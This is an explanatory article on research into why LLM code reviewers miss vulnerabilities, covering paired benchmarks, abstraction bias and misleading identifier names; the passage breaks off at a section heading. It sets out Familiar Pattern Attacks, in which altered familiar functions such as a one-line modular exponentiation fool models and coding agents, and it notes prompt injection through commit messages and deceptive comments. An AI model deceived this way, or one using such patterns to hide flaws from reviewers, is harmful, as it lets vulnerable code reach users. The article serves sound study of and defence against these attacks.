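# How language models miss vulnerabilities in code they think they understand

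## How language models review code for security

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Much of that text is source code, so a developer can give an LLM some code and ask whether it contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. An LLM reviewer is a model used in this way, either alone or inside a review tool.

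Language models do find real flaws. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, 14 of them high-severity. But language models also judge vulnerable code to be safe, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the code.

Security researchers catalogue flaws in two ways. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry records a vulnerability in a particular product, while a CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) entry describes a type of weakness, such as writing past the end of a buffer, that may occur in thousands of products.

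### What the reviewer receives and returns

In the simplest research set-up, the model receives only one function. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, asked for a verdict of vulnerable or not vulnerable on the first line, followed by a short justification that gave either the class of bug and the path through the code that leads to it, or why the function is safe. Other set-ups supply a whole file or a pull request, which is a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before merging. A pull request comes with a title, a description, commit messages and the author's details, and review tools such as PR-Agent and CodeRabbit give the model some of this metadata along with the changed lines. The model also receives comments in the source code, and may receive the output of other security tools.

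Shahriar and colleagues point out that most research has treated the verdict as a function of the code alone, although in a working tool it depends on both the code and the context. Their prompts combine the context, the code and a required answer format into a single text, any part of which can affect the verdict. The model returns a small structured record with a verdict, a location and an explanation of at most ten words.

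Static analysis can mean any method of judging what a program does by examining its code without running it, but the term usually refers to tools that, unlike language models, follow fixed rules. Liu and Gao (2026) built one for C and C++ in *Trusting the Tool*. For each sensitive operation in a function, it lists the guards that hold on every path to that operation. A guard is a check, such as a bounds or null check, that must hold for an operation to be safe. A tool of this kind always gives the same result for the same code, and a comment praising the author does not affect that result.

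However, a static analyser's rules cover only what somebody thought to write down. Liu and Gao, summarising earlier work, note that static analysers miss many real bugs and that false alarms are a main reason developers stop using them. An LLM reviewer can notice a flaw that no rule covers, but it can also give different answers about the same code on different runs. For this reason, Cichoń and Dmitruk asked about every function three times and took the majority answer.

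### Why every reader of code has to abstract

People reading a program don't work out everything in it. A forty-line function may call a dozen others, each of which calls more, and a reader who sees a call to a sorting routine assumes that it sorts. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, raise a related problem with reviewing functions in isolation. Whether such a function is safe may depend on whether its callers have already cleaned the input, or on what the rest of the system guarantees, and even a human would struggle to decide without that context. So the reader fills the gap with an assumption, which is usually right.

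Psychologists studied this habit in programmers long before language models existed. In 1984 Soloway and Ehrlich, in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, proposed that experts know "programming plans", which are stock fragments of code for common jobs, and "rules of discourse", which are conventions for putting those fragments together. One such convention is that a variable's name should fit its function. Détienne describes their test of the idea in *Expert Programming Knowledge*. They deleted a line from a short program and asked people to fill it in, without telling them what the program was for. Some versions of the program followed the usual conventions and others broke them. Experts did better than novices overall, but their performance dropped more when a program was unconventional. When experts made errors, they tended to supply the line that the conventional program would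 have needed, which also fits the theory.

An earlier paper, *Tacit Programming Knowledge* (Soloway and Ehrlich, 1982), shows the reasoning more closely. It used a program that prints the square root of a number N ten times, with the line that sets N missing. Just before the square root is a guard that turns a negative N into a positive one. Experienced programmers mostly filled the blank with an instruction to read N in from outside. Programmers do not normally check for negative numbers unless negative numbers can arrive, so the guard was evidence about where N came from. The experienced programmers kept to this answer in a second version, where an earlier line set N to zero and so hinted at a different answer; novices switched significantly more often. The experts' inference is a good one, but it rests on a convention about how people write programs, not on any line that shows where N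 comes from.

A name, like a guard, can lead readers to make assumptions about code they haven't read yet. Détienne had experienced programmers read Pascal programs one instruction at a time and say aloud what they expected. When they read the declaration of an integer called I, they inferred that it was a counter and that a loop would follow. In a later study, *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013) asked people to predict the exact output of ten small Python programs. Experience helped in most cases but could hurt a good deal when assumptions about related lines were wrong.

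None of these people were looking for security flaws, and the programs were tiny. Similar behaviour also would not show that a model and a programmer make the error for the same reason. Still, the human results suggest looking at code that is almost what an experienced reader would expect. Researchers have since measured a counterpart in language models called abstraction bias, in which a model infers what code does from the pattern it resembles instead of from its actual lines.

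A pilot experiment by Liu and Gao suggests that a language model can describe a function accurately and still misjudge whether it is secure. They had one model, deepseek-chat, reason step by step about short Python programs, and then checked its statements. Of the 337 statements they could test against the structure of the program, none was wrong. The same model then audited 30 pairs of vulnerable and fixed C/C++ functions and judged only 10 pairs correctly. Liu and Gao read the answers and found that what the model wrote about particular lines was almost always true, but it left things out or drew the wrong conclusion from true statements. The experiment was small and used only one model, and short Python programs are easier to follow than production C code.

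### Measuring a reviewer

Recall is the share of vulnerable samples that the reviewer flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-vulnerable samples that it flags. Both measures are needed because a reviewer can reach perfect recall by flagging everything.

Suppose a test contains 100 vulnerable functions and the fixed version of each, and a reviewer flags 97 functions in each group. Its recall is 97%, but its false positive rate is also 97%, so it cannot tell the two groups apart. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, is still 0.66, which looks respectable.

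Paired evaluation corrects this false impression by testing the reviewer on both a vulnerable function and its fixed version. The reviewer gets credit only if it flags the vulnerable one and clears the fixed one. The reviewer in the example cleared only three fixed functions, so it can get at most three of the 100 pairs right.

A reviewer can get a pair wrong by flagging both versions, clearing both, or reversing them, which means clearing the vulnerable version and flagging the other. Reversed pairs help show when correct answers are due to luck. A reviewer that ignored its input and flagged each function with probability *p* would get *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs right and reverse the same share, which is a quarter each at *p* = 0.5. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones, which gives this reviewer a score of zero. When every answer contains a verdict,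 the score equals recall minus the false positive rate.

Much of this research draws on one dataset, PrimeVul, which Ding and colleagues built because they distrusted the earlier ones. Researchers had usually collected vulnerable functions by finding a commit (a recorded change to a project's code) that fixed a security flaw and labeling every function it changed as vulnerable, but such commits often change harmless code too. An earlier check of BigVul, a widely used dataset built this way, had found that only 25% of its "vulnerable" labels were correct. PrimeVul labels a function vulnerable if it was the only one the fixing commit changed, or if the public description of the CVE points to it. When Ding and colleagues checked samples of 50 functions by hand, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. The dataset holds 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign C/C++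 functions and covers 140 CWEs.

It also contains 5,480 pairs whose two versions share at least 80% of their text. The paper lists 564 of these pairs for testing, but later work generally uses a test set of 435 pairs. *Reva* (2026) and Cichoń and Dmitruk both give this count.

The first results were poor. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judged 12.94% of the pairs correctly when it reasoned step by step, compared with 22.70% for random guessing. That comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4, which flagged both versions in more than half of the pairs and so had few chances to be right by luck. Subtracting the pairs judged backwards from those judged correctly gives GPT-4 a score of about 5 percentage points and random guessing about -2, so GPT-4 was slightly better than chance at telling the two versions apart.

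Pair scores have changed little in two years. Cichoń and Dmitruk gave 200 of the PrimeVul test pairs to seven newer models, which judged between 7% and 18% of them correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9% and GPT-5.2 scored 8%, though both already have successors. They also ran a larger test on 1,000 pairs from several sources, including PrimeVul. The table gives the results for four of the models, with recall and false positive rate calculated from the published pair outcomes.

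| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Pairs right | Pairs reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 84% | 11% | 2% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 78% | 57% | 25% | 4% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71% | 55% | 18% | 2% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 51% | 45% | 10% | 3% | 0.52 |

GPT-5.2 is similar to the reviewer in the worked example. It has the highest recall in the table and ties for the highest F1, but it gets only about one pair in nine right.

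Cichoń and Dmitruk found that 64 of 68 models gave the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function the same verdict more often than would be expected if the two verdicts were independent. They conclude that the text shared by both versions determines the verdict, and that the fix, the only part that matters, often doesn't change it.

The low scores need careful interpretation because some pairs are undecidable from the function alone, and nobody has measured how well people do on them. Higher scores are also possible. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a system of several cooperating models that reached 64% on the 435 PrimeVul pairs by first writing out what the code was supposed to do. They also found signs that models' internal activations contain information that their verdicts do not reflect. A simple classifier trained on these activations ranked the vulnerable version above the fixed one in a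 median of 78% of pairs of nearly equal length. For the six models where they compared the two methods, the written verdicts scored 50 to 57% on the full set of pairs. However, the classifier seems to have learned to spot code that a fix adds, and it did little better than chance on fixes that removed code.

### Mistakes, biases and prompt injection

A model that misses a flaw may have made an ordinary mistake. For example, the code may have been hard, or the model may have miscounted the length of a buffer, without any irrelevant feature of the submission influencing its answer.

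A bias is a consistent shift in verdicts caused by something that should not matter. Shahriar and colleagues test for it by changing the context around the same code. They compare how often the model flags a set of functions in a reassuring context, such as one that names a senior security engineer as the author, and in an alarming one, such as one that names a newly hired junior developer. If the two rates differ, the model is susceptible to that cue. A single wrong verdict cannot establish this, because the model might have missed the flaw whoever was named as the author. When the suspected cause is in the code itself, such as a close resemblance to a famous algorithm, the experimenter has to vary the code and make sure the flaw is equally easy to see in both versions.

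In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text the model reads. For example, an attacker might use a commit message to tell the reviewer to report no problems, hoping the model will treat this as a command from its operator. Shahriar and colleagues cite work showing that input filters and protective prompts can detect and neutralise such explicit attacks. An author's job title gives these filters nothing to detect, because it contains no instruction, is a normal part of a pull request, and may well be true.

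A deliberately false comment is harder to classify. A comment stating that an earlier function has already checked the length of the input, when no such check exists, is deceptive but contains no instruction, and the reviewer can still look for the check. If the reviewer accepts the comment without comparing it with the code, that is deference, which is a bias because an unsupported claim has changed the verdict although the flaw is unchanged.

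## Familiar algorithms with one small change

Abstraction bias can occur even when the reviewer has only the code, with no false comment or impressive job title to mislead it. The reviewer recognises the code as something common and gives the answer that would be right for the common version. Bernstein, Beste and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know This Function*, tested this with short, well-known functions that each contained one small change. Three widely used models usually missed the change, even when warned to look for it.

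Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel and the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany posted the paper in August 2025 and told OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problem the same month. They posted a revised version in December, and the paper appeared at NDSS 2026, a security conference.

### A vowel check with a letter missing

One of their examples is a function that decides whether a character is a vowel:

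```python
def is_vowel(c):
    return c in "aeioAEIOU"
```

The second line is true if the character `c` appears in the string. The string should contain the five vowels in both lower and upper case, but the lower-case "u" is missing, so `is_vowel('u')` returns False. The function gives the right answer for every other letter, so someone who tried it on a few would probably notice nothing wrong. The models still treated it as a check for all the vowels.

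Language models read text in chunks of several characters, which can make a missing letter hard to detect, so the vowel check would be weak evidence by itself. Another example avoids this problem. A function finds the nth prime number, but its return statement plainly subtracts one. The fifth prime is 11, so the function returns 10 for n = 5, but the model answers 11.

Bernstein and colleagues think the cause lies in training. They suggest that a model trained on many versions of a common algorithm learns to associate how the code looks with what it usually does, and then recalls that usual behaviour when it sees similar code instead of following the lines. The experienced programmers in Soloway and Ehrlich's studies did something similar when they filled a blank with the line that a conventional program would have needed. The experiments on models measured only their answers, so this explanation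 of what happens inside them is still a hypothesis.

### The formal definition

Call the familiar function P and the slightly altered one P′. Write exec(P) for the result of running P, and f(P) for what a model f takes P to do. The altered function is what the paper calls a deception pattern if

exec(P′) ≠ exec(P) and f(P′) ≈ f(P).

The altered function behaves differently from the original when run, but the model treats the two as the same. For the vowel check with the input "u", exec(P) is True and exec(P′) is False, but the model gives True for both.

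Whether a function counts as a deception pattern depends on the model. One that deceives GPT-4o may not deceive a later model, in which case it is an ordinary bug for that model.

A Familiar Pattern Attack (FPA) inserts a familiar function with one small change into a larger program, where the function's result decides whether some added code runs. The original function would make the added code run and alter the program's behavior. The change prevents this, so the program behaves exactly as it did before the attack. The model misses the change and predicts that the added code runs.

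The extra code might be a check on user input, in which case the model would treat the program as having a protection it lacks. The attack can also make code that runs look inactive to the model.

Attackers have long hidden code by scrambling it, but scrambled code looks suspicious. An altered vowel check is short and tidy, so a filter that searches for strange-looking code would not flag it.

### The main experiment

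The researchers had language models write 50 short Python functions for jobs such as validating data, enforcing security rules and processing text. They left out any function whose output the models predicted correctly less than 65% of the time, because they could not have attributed a failure on such a function to the attack.

They then tested three versions of each function. The clean version had nothing added. The control version contained a familiar function in its usual form, inserted without changing what the program did. The third version contained the altered function. If the models also did badly on the control version, the extra code would probably be the cause, not the small change.

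The researchers inserted each of the ten altered patterns into each of the 50 functions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each predicted the output of every program ten times, giving up to 5,000 answers per model for the altered version alone. The models usually reasoned at length before answering, so another language model extracted the final answer, which the researchers compared with the program's actual output. Accuracy for each program is the number of correct answers divided by ten.

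| Model | Clean | Familiar function, unaltered | Familiar function, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 93.5% | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3% | 77.2% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.2% | 88.2% | 24.1% |
| Mean | 89.1% | 86.3% | 16.7% |

Adding a familiar function cost the models less than 3 percentage points on average. Altering it cost them another 70.

The models' accuracy of 17% was also much worse than guessing. The altered function decides whether a piece of code runs, so a model that guessed would be right about half the time. The errors therefore mostly lean towards the answer that would be correct for the original function, a pattern that ordinary slips in a long calculation wouldn't produce.

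Repeating a question and taking the majority answer, as Cichoń and Dmitruk did, helps when errors are random, but here it would make things worse. If each answer had an independent 16.7% chance of being right, the majority of three answers would be right only about 7% of the time. Repetition would at least expose a less confident kind of failure that Bernstein and colleagues also noticed, in which a model described both branches of a program at once or changed its account from one run to the next.

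### Removing the names

The names may have caused the errors, since a reader who sees a function called `is_vowel` may skip its body. To test this, the researchers replaced every name in the familiar functions with a random string.

After the renaming, accuracy on the altered version rose from 11.7% to 18.9%. (The paper labels these figures "attack success rate", but they make sense only as the models' accuracy.) Accuracy on the control version fell from 95.2% to 87.6%, so the models could still follow most of the renamed code. The alteration lowered accuracy by 83.5 percentage points before the renaming and by 68.7 after it, so names explain some of the effect, but less than a fifth.

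The experiment shows that the models did not depend on names, but it doesn't show whether they recognised the structure of the code or distinctive constants inside it. Renaming removes the word `is_vowel` but leaves the string of vowels, and a line that checks for a character in "aeioAEIOU" is about as recognisable as before.

Names may matter more when the code is hard to recognise. *Obfuscation Improves AI Code Comprehension?!*, an informal test on a personal website, used a disguised program that estimates π from random points. One model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, did surprisingly well when the program had descriptive names, but its performance collapsed when meaningless letters replaced them. With the structure disguised, the model seems to have relied on the names. Bernstein and colleagues, by contrast, left nearly all of the structure intact. A result from one model on one program isn't conclusive,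 and misleading names are a separate problem.

### Changing the language

The researchers also translated their altered patterns by hand from Python into C, Rust and Go, using the natural form in each language. For example, a search for a character in a string might become an array of characters or a switch statement, which lists the possible cases. The table gives the mean for the three models.

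| Language | Clean | Familiar function, unaltered | Familiar function, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 89.1% | 86.3% | 16.7% |
| C | 70.9% | 79.5% | 24.6% |
| Rust | 77.7% | 78.9% | 19.3% |
| Go | 85.1% | 79.0% | 21.8% |

In C, the models did better on the control version than on the clean one, although the control version is the same program with more code in it. Claude's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 80.3%. Extra code should not make a program easier to follow, so differences of 10 or even 20 points in this table may mean very little. The alteration, however, lowered the models' accuracy by more than 54 points in every language.

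Translating the code by hand into Rust did not make the models examine it more closely, which suggests that they recognise the algorithm and not just memorised stretches of Python text. The translations carry the same bugs in a new syntax, though, so they are not new evidence that many patterns work.

### Warning the model

The obvious remedy is to tell the model about the trick, so the researchers put a detailed warning before every question. In it, they explained how Familiar Pattern Attacks work, gave an example of a subtle bug in a familiar function, and told the model to check the logic rather than rely on the code looking familiar.

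Mean accuracy on the altered version was 16.7% both with and without the warning. With the warning, Gemini's accuracy rose slightly, from 24.1% to 27.0%, but Claude's fell from 17.1% to 14.8% and GPT-4o's from 8.9% to 8.3%. On the control version, accuracy rose from 86.3% to 88.8% with the warning.

Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the bias is deep in the model and not a failure to follow instructions. They may be right, but the accuracy figures do not show whether the models ignored the warning or tried to check the code and misread it as the familiar version. The researchers also tested only one warning. A prompt that required the model to write out every variable's value after each line might work better, since a general instruction to be careful doesn't specify where to look. Still, this warning was about as explicit as a general one can be, and many real review prompts are far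 less explicit.

Bernstein and colleagues think it would be very difficult to remove the repeated algorithms from the training data, which could reduce the bias if familiarity is the cause. Programmers write the same algorithm in countless ways, so a tool that removes duplicates would have to recognise when two different-looking functions do the same thing. The paper also cites work which found that removing common patterns makes models worse at code in general and does little to reduce the bias. A model that had never seen a sorting routine would also not be much use as a reviewer.

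### Is familiarity the cause?

The control version rules out the possibility that the added code was too much for the models. But a model can get the unaltered prime function right without tracing it, by recognising the function and recalling that the fifth prime is 11. Success on the control version therefore doesn't prove that the model could have traced the code. Some failures on the altered version may come from an inability to trace the algorithm rather than a habit of skipping it.

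This objection is weaker for the vowel check, which has almost nothing to trace. For longer algorithms, a good test would put the same small change into an unfamiliar function of similar length and difficulty. If the models noticed the change there but missed it in the familiar function, familiarity would be the best explanation. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison of this kind. They tested how well ten models' reasoning about code generalizes, using programs that resemble the training data and programs that do not, including mutated versions of other programs.

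Liu and Gao's pilot experiment also seems to conflict with the idea that models skip local detail, because the tested model's statements about particular lines were almost always true. Both findings can hold if models read lines accurately in most code and take shortcuts only where they are confident of the answer, which is roughly what Bernstein and colleagues propose.

They also found that altered versions of some familiar functions deceived the models much more often than others. Altered prime checks and vowel checks often deceived them, while altered functions for approximating π often did not. They suspect the effect depends on how confidently the model identifies the algorithm, but leave the question open.

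### From predicting output to finding vulnerabilities

The models in the main experiment had to predict what a program would output, not whether the code was secure, and the altered functions were not vulnerabilities in themselves. A model doing a security review is looking for something wrong, so it may be more likely to spot a missing letter, and it often doesn't need to work out an exact value.

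The same team's tests of defensive uses show how much the task can matter. A developer might plant altered patterns in published code to stop others from using a model to copy it. To test this, the researchers asked the models to rewrite the 50 functions so that they looked like another developer's work but behaved the same. The rewritten code worked 84.3% of the time when the models were given the control versions and 49.7% when they were given the altered ones.

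GPT-4o was the worst of the three models at predicting the output of altered programs but the best at rewriting them. Its rewritten versions worked 71.9% of the time, compared with 45.8% for Gemini and 31.5% for Claude. One possible reason is that a model can copy a line faithfully without understanding it. A model's score on one of these tasks does not reliably predict its score on the other, and there is no reason to expect vulnerability detection to be more predictable.

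The second defensive test involved web scraping, the automatic collection of text from websites. The researchers planted irrelevant text, such as pizza recipes, in the source code of web pages. An altered version of a familiar function controlled whether the text appeared, and kept it hidden from visitors. The researchers asked the models to summarise what a visitor would see. The summaries left out the hidden text 65.5% of the time when the page used the unaltered function, but only 12.0% of the time when it used the altered one.

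These defences have a drawback that the experiments did not measure. A pattern that misleads a plagiarist's model will also mislead a model checking the code for flaws, and the next person to maintain the code inherits a function with a deliberate mistake in it.

Many real vulnerabilities are small departures from a familiar pattern. A loop that copies data into a buffer is as common as a vowel check, and using `<=` where the loop needs `<` can make it write one element past the end. A reviewer that recognises the buffer copy but doesn't check the comparison closely would miss the bug. The output experiment makes this kind of miss plausible but doesn't measure how often it happens.

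To test whether a language model notices a small change to a familiar algorithm, an evaluation could pair each familiar function with a copy that contains a harmful change. A model that takes both versions for the standard algorithm would mark both as safe and score zero on that pair.

### Why 16.7% is not an error rate

The ten patterns in the main experiment were the first ten the researchers found that deceived GPT-4o, not a random sample of small bugs. GPT-4o's poor score is therefore partly a result of how the patterns were chosen.

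The successes were also a small minority. In a separate count, the team made 1,000 attempts to produce a working pattern in each of two settings, with one try per familiar function. They found 81 working patterns with textbook algorithms and 88 with functions modelled on real-world code.

These models could miss well over 8% of small changes to familiar code, because a failed attempt doesn't necessarily mean the model noticed the change. An attempt could also fail because the altered code didn't run or because the change made no difference to the output, and the totals don't separate these cases.

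The averages are also less precise than they look, because the thousands of answers all depend on the same ten alterations. Another ten might have given noticeably different figures.

The researchers chose patterns that deceived GPT-4o, so the results for Claude and Gemini are more informative. Claude got 83% of the altered programs wrong and Gemini 76%. If one company's model misses a change, another's is therefore likely to miss it too, at least for patterns like these. Bernstein and colleagues attribute this to similar training data. The overlap makes a second model less useful to an auditor for catching the first one's mistakes.

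Honest developers will seldom write a pattern that deceives the reviewer by accident, but the failure can still be serious because an attacker can search for such patterns and needs only one. A program can find them automatically for a few cents each, and the number found was still rising steadily when the researchers stopped. They take this as a sign that a list of known bad patterns could not block the attack.

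### Reasoning models and one stubborn exception

In the August 2025 version, the researchers assumed that the person using the reviewer would not run the code. They also assumed that the extra time and cost would keep this person from using a reasoning model, which works through a long series of steps before it answers. The main experiment therefore excluded both running the code and using reasoning models, though the paper includes a small exploratory test of three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

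These stronger models caught most of the patterns from the main experiment that had fooled the faster models, an improvement that the warning did not produce.

One pattern that still worked comes from a function for modular exponentiation, a staple of cryptographic code. The function raises a number, the base, to some power. If the caller also supplies a modulus, the function returns only the remainder after dividing by it. Many versions start by reducing the base:

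```python
if mod:
    base %= mod
```

The statement `base %= mod` replaces the base with its remainder after division by the modulus. If there is no modulus, the base stays as it is. The altered version puts this on one line:

```python
base %= mod if mod else base
```

This line always takes a remainder, although it looks like a shorter form of the same instruction, which reduces the base only if there is a modulus. The conditional, `mod if mod else base`, is the whole right-hand side, so it determines only which number to divide by. The result is correct when there is a modulus, but otherwise Python computes `base % base`, which is zero for any nonzero base.

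For 3 to the power of 4 with a modulus of 5, both versions return 1, because 81 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. With no modulus, the original returns 81 and the altered version returns 0. A test suite that always supplied a modulus would never reveal the difference.

When the researchers built this line into a full attack, the reasoning models' accuracy fell from 100% to 13% on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 20%, and Claude 4.1 Opus got every answer wrong.

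Many human programmers would misread the line too, but the models seem to have gone wrong only in the algorithm where the line's purpose was already familiar. The researchers tried the same one-line form in other functions by hand and did not find that it caused errors there. If the problem were how Python groups the line, the models should have failed in those functions as well. This is perhaps the paper's best evidence for abstraction bias, although it rests on one pattern and some informal checks.

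### Later tests and newer models

In the final version of the paper, Bernstein and colleagues make a broader claim, describing the attacks in the abstract as effective against reasoning models as well as basic ones. They explain the change in the slides for their conference talk, reporting that patterns found with GPT-4o had limited success against strong reasoning models, but that patterns found with o3 worked much better. The o3 patterns reduced the mean accuracy of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude 4 model from 97.8% to 29.0%. They reduced the mean accuracy of the three older models from 89.1% to 14.0%, slightly lower than with GPT-4o's patterns.

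The same caution about selection applies here, since the search again kept what worked. Still, the results suggest that a more capable reviewer is harder to fool but still has the weakness, and that a change subtle enough to get past a strong model usually gets past weaker ones too. A team that tests its new reviewer only on patterns found using an older model may therefore trust it too much.

The slides also report a test of coding agents, which are tools that let a model work through a whole project and run code as it goes. The researchers tested Cursor, an AI code editor, and GitHub Copilot on 50 popular code repositories, with GPT-5 as the model. The attack's highest success rate was 97%. The agents could have run the code to see the real result, but according to the researchers, they were so confident in the familiar pattern that they didn't. The team now recommends running the code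 for critical tasks such as vulnerability detection, and for any code from an untrusted source.

All of these models date from 2024 and 2025 and already have successors, so the percentages don't show how often a current model would fail. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that a newer model's verdict often stays the same after the code is fixed. This is only a partial comparison, because their functions came from real projects and were not built around famous algorithms, so the cause may be quite different. To measure abstraction bias in a current model, researchers would need to search for new patterns using a model at least as strong, and report how many small changes the reviewer caught as well as how many it missed.

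## Function names and labels that misdescribe the code

Names explained only a small part of the errors with altered algorithms, but a name can also mislead in code that doesn't resemble anything famous. Take this function:

```python
def is_positive(n):
    return n >= 0
```

A function named `is_positive` returns True for zero, which is not a positive number. Its name misdescribes its body, and only the body affects what the program does, so a reviewer who can see both has no good reason to rely on the name.

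Now suppose the reviewer receives only this function, and the definition of `is_positive` is in another file:

```python
def average(total, count):
    if is_positive(count):
        return total / count
    return 0
```

If `is_positive` does what its name suggests, the guard prevents division by a count of zero. With the definition above, zero passes the guard and the program crashes. A reviewer who sees only `average` can't tell which is the case. Most names are accurate, so it is sensible to assume that this one is, but it would be a mistake to call `average` safe without mentioning that this depends on code the reviewer hasn't seen.

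Relying on a name is a bias only when a model follows the name despite visible code that contradicts it. Many renaming experiments don't separate this bias from reasonable reliance on names.

### An early test on vulnerable code

Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, tested eight models on 228 pieces of C and Python code. Of these, 150 were altered versions of other test cases, and the researchers checked that a human expert could still find any flaw in them. They gave functions or parameters random names in some and used misleading names in others, such as "non_vulnerable" for an unsafe function or "vulnerable" for a safe one.

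Random names did only limited damage. The researchers tested each kind of renaming on 12 cases, with three prompts. With random names, Code Llama 34B and two chat models based on Google's PaLM 2 went from a right answer to a wrong one in at most 3 of the 12 cases under any prompt, and often in none.

A model may give the same answer when names change because it flags everything, not because it read the code well. With the simplest prompt, Code Llama had flagged both the vulnerable and the patched version of two programs in all ten runs.

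The abstract of Ullah and colleagues' paper reports wrong answers in 26% and 17% of cases after names were changed or library functions were added. It does not make clear whether these figures refer to the two kinds of change or to PaLM 2 and GPT-4. The paper also describes a bias towards security-related names that led models to overlook actual vulnerabilities. The study is more useful for its design than for its numbers, because the models are now three years old and, with 12 cases per change, a single answer shifts the result by about 8 percentage points.

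### What a drop in accuracy shows

Names can be useful evidence of what code does, so a model that does worse after renaming has not necessarily done anything wrong. *When Names Disappear* (2025) gives the example of a Minesweeper program with names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`. A model summarised the program's purpose when it had these names, but narrated the code line by line without them. The names were good evidence that the program was a game.

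The same paper reports that models also became worse at predicting a program's output when the names were removed. This is more surprising, because the names don't affect the output, but it shows only that names help models follow code, as they help people.

An experimenter needs to test the same code with both neutral and misleading names to detect a bias. A model that does well with neutral names can work out the answer from the rest of the code. If it then does badly with misleading names, the names have overridden evidence that it was able to use.

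Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, made this comparison with 600 functions from a public dataset. They replaced the names defined inside each function with either placeholders such as `func0` and `var1` or names borrowed from an unrelated function. Each model then saw the code and chose between two descriptions, one of the function itself and one of the function that had supplied the borrowed names.

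| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Borrowed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Replacing the names with placeholders made almost no difference to the last three models, so they did not need the names to recognise the function. But borrowed names lowered their scores by 20 to 25 percentage points. This is a bias in the strict sense, because the models could see the code that contradicted the names. GPT-3.5-turbo did only slightly better than chance.

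The three stronger models still chose the right description about three times out of four despite the misleading names. When Shen and colleagues asked for a written summary instead, the summaries became more similar to a description of the function the names came from, but they still matched the real function more closely.

Models also had to finish incomplete functions. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 86% with the original names, 89% with placeholder names and 57% with names borrowed from other functions. In one case, the existing lines had begun to calculate how far numbers lie from their average. When the function was renamed `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5-turbo continued by counting odd and even numbers. A reasonable programmer would also have taken that name into account, though.

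The name of an unfinished function is reasonable evidence of what the missing lines should do, and the researchers had withheld the task description. Completing code is therefore a weaker test of bias than choosing a description for finished code.

Misleading names had little effect on models' accuracy when they were asked directly about the relevant code. Shen and colleagues picked 317 variables whose type, such as a number or a list, was already clear from nearby lines. They replaced each name with a placeholder or a name that suggested a different type, then asked three models for the variable's type. Accuracy moved by at most 3.2 percentage points from its original level, and no change was statistically significant. The `>=` in `is_positive` is just as easy to read, but a security reviewer has to decide to check that line without being asked about it.

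Warning models about misleading names helped somewhat, unlike the warning about familiar patterns. Shen and colleagues told models that names might have changed and had them substitute neutral names before summarising the code. Several scores improved, but none returned to its original level. Training smaller models on code with placeholder names also helped against misleading names, but made their summaries of ordinary code slightly worse. Replacing names removes accurate information as well as misleading information.

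### Models that reason before answering

A model that works through code step by step might rely less on names. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) tested this in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, using 20 short Python and JavaScript functions that an earlier study had given to 50 computer science undergraduates. The task was to predict the exact output. The table compares the students with the two strongest of the seven models tested, both of which reason before answering.

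| | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |

Both models handled neutral names, but their accuracy fell by about 10 to 12 percentage points when the names were misleading. This is the same pattern that Shen and colleagues found, on a task where the code fully determines the answer. The other five models got less than a quarter of the answers right even with the original names, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of names.

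The most experienced students did better with misleading names, which Le and colleagues take as a sign that experts rely more on structure. They may be right, but judging from the published percentages, this group gave only about 27 answers in that condition.

Misleading names lowered the models' scores mainly in JavaScript. When they replaced neutral names, the DeepSeek model fell from 58% to 38% in JavaScript but only from 70% to 65% in Python. SmolLM3 fell from 45% to 26% in JavaScript and barely changed in Python. Each language had ten functions, so a few difficult ones could account for the difference.

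A model's confidence would not have reliably exposed these errors. On a larger set of 50 problems, Le and colleagues compared how confident the models were in their wrong answers under neutral and misleading names. Confidence fell on 26 problems and rose on 24.

These models are tiny by current standards. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) is a case study of a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, which had to reconstruct readable code from a deliberately scrambled version. Wrong but plausible names survived in its output. Copying a name doesn't prove that the model believed it, but the false names could still mislead the next reader of the reconstructed code.

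### Six changes that should not affect a verdict

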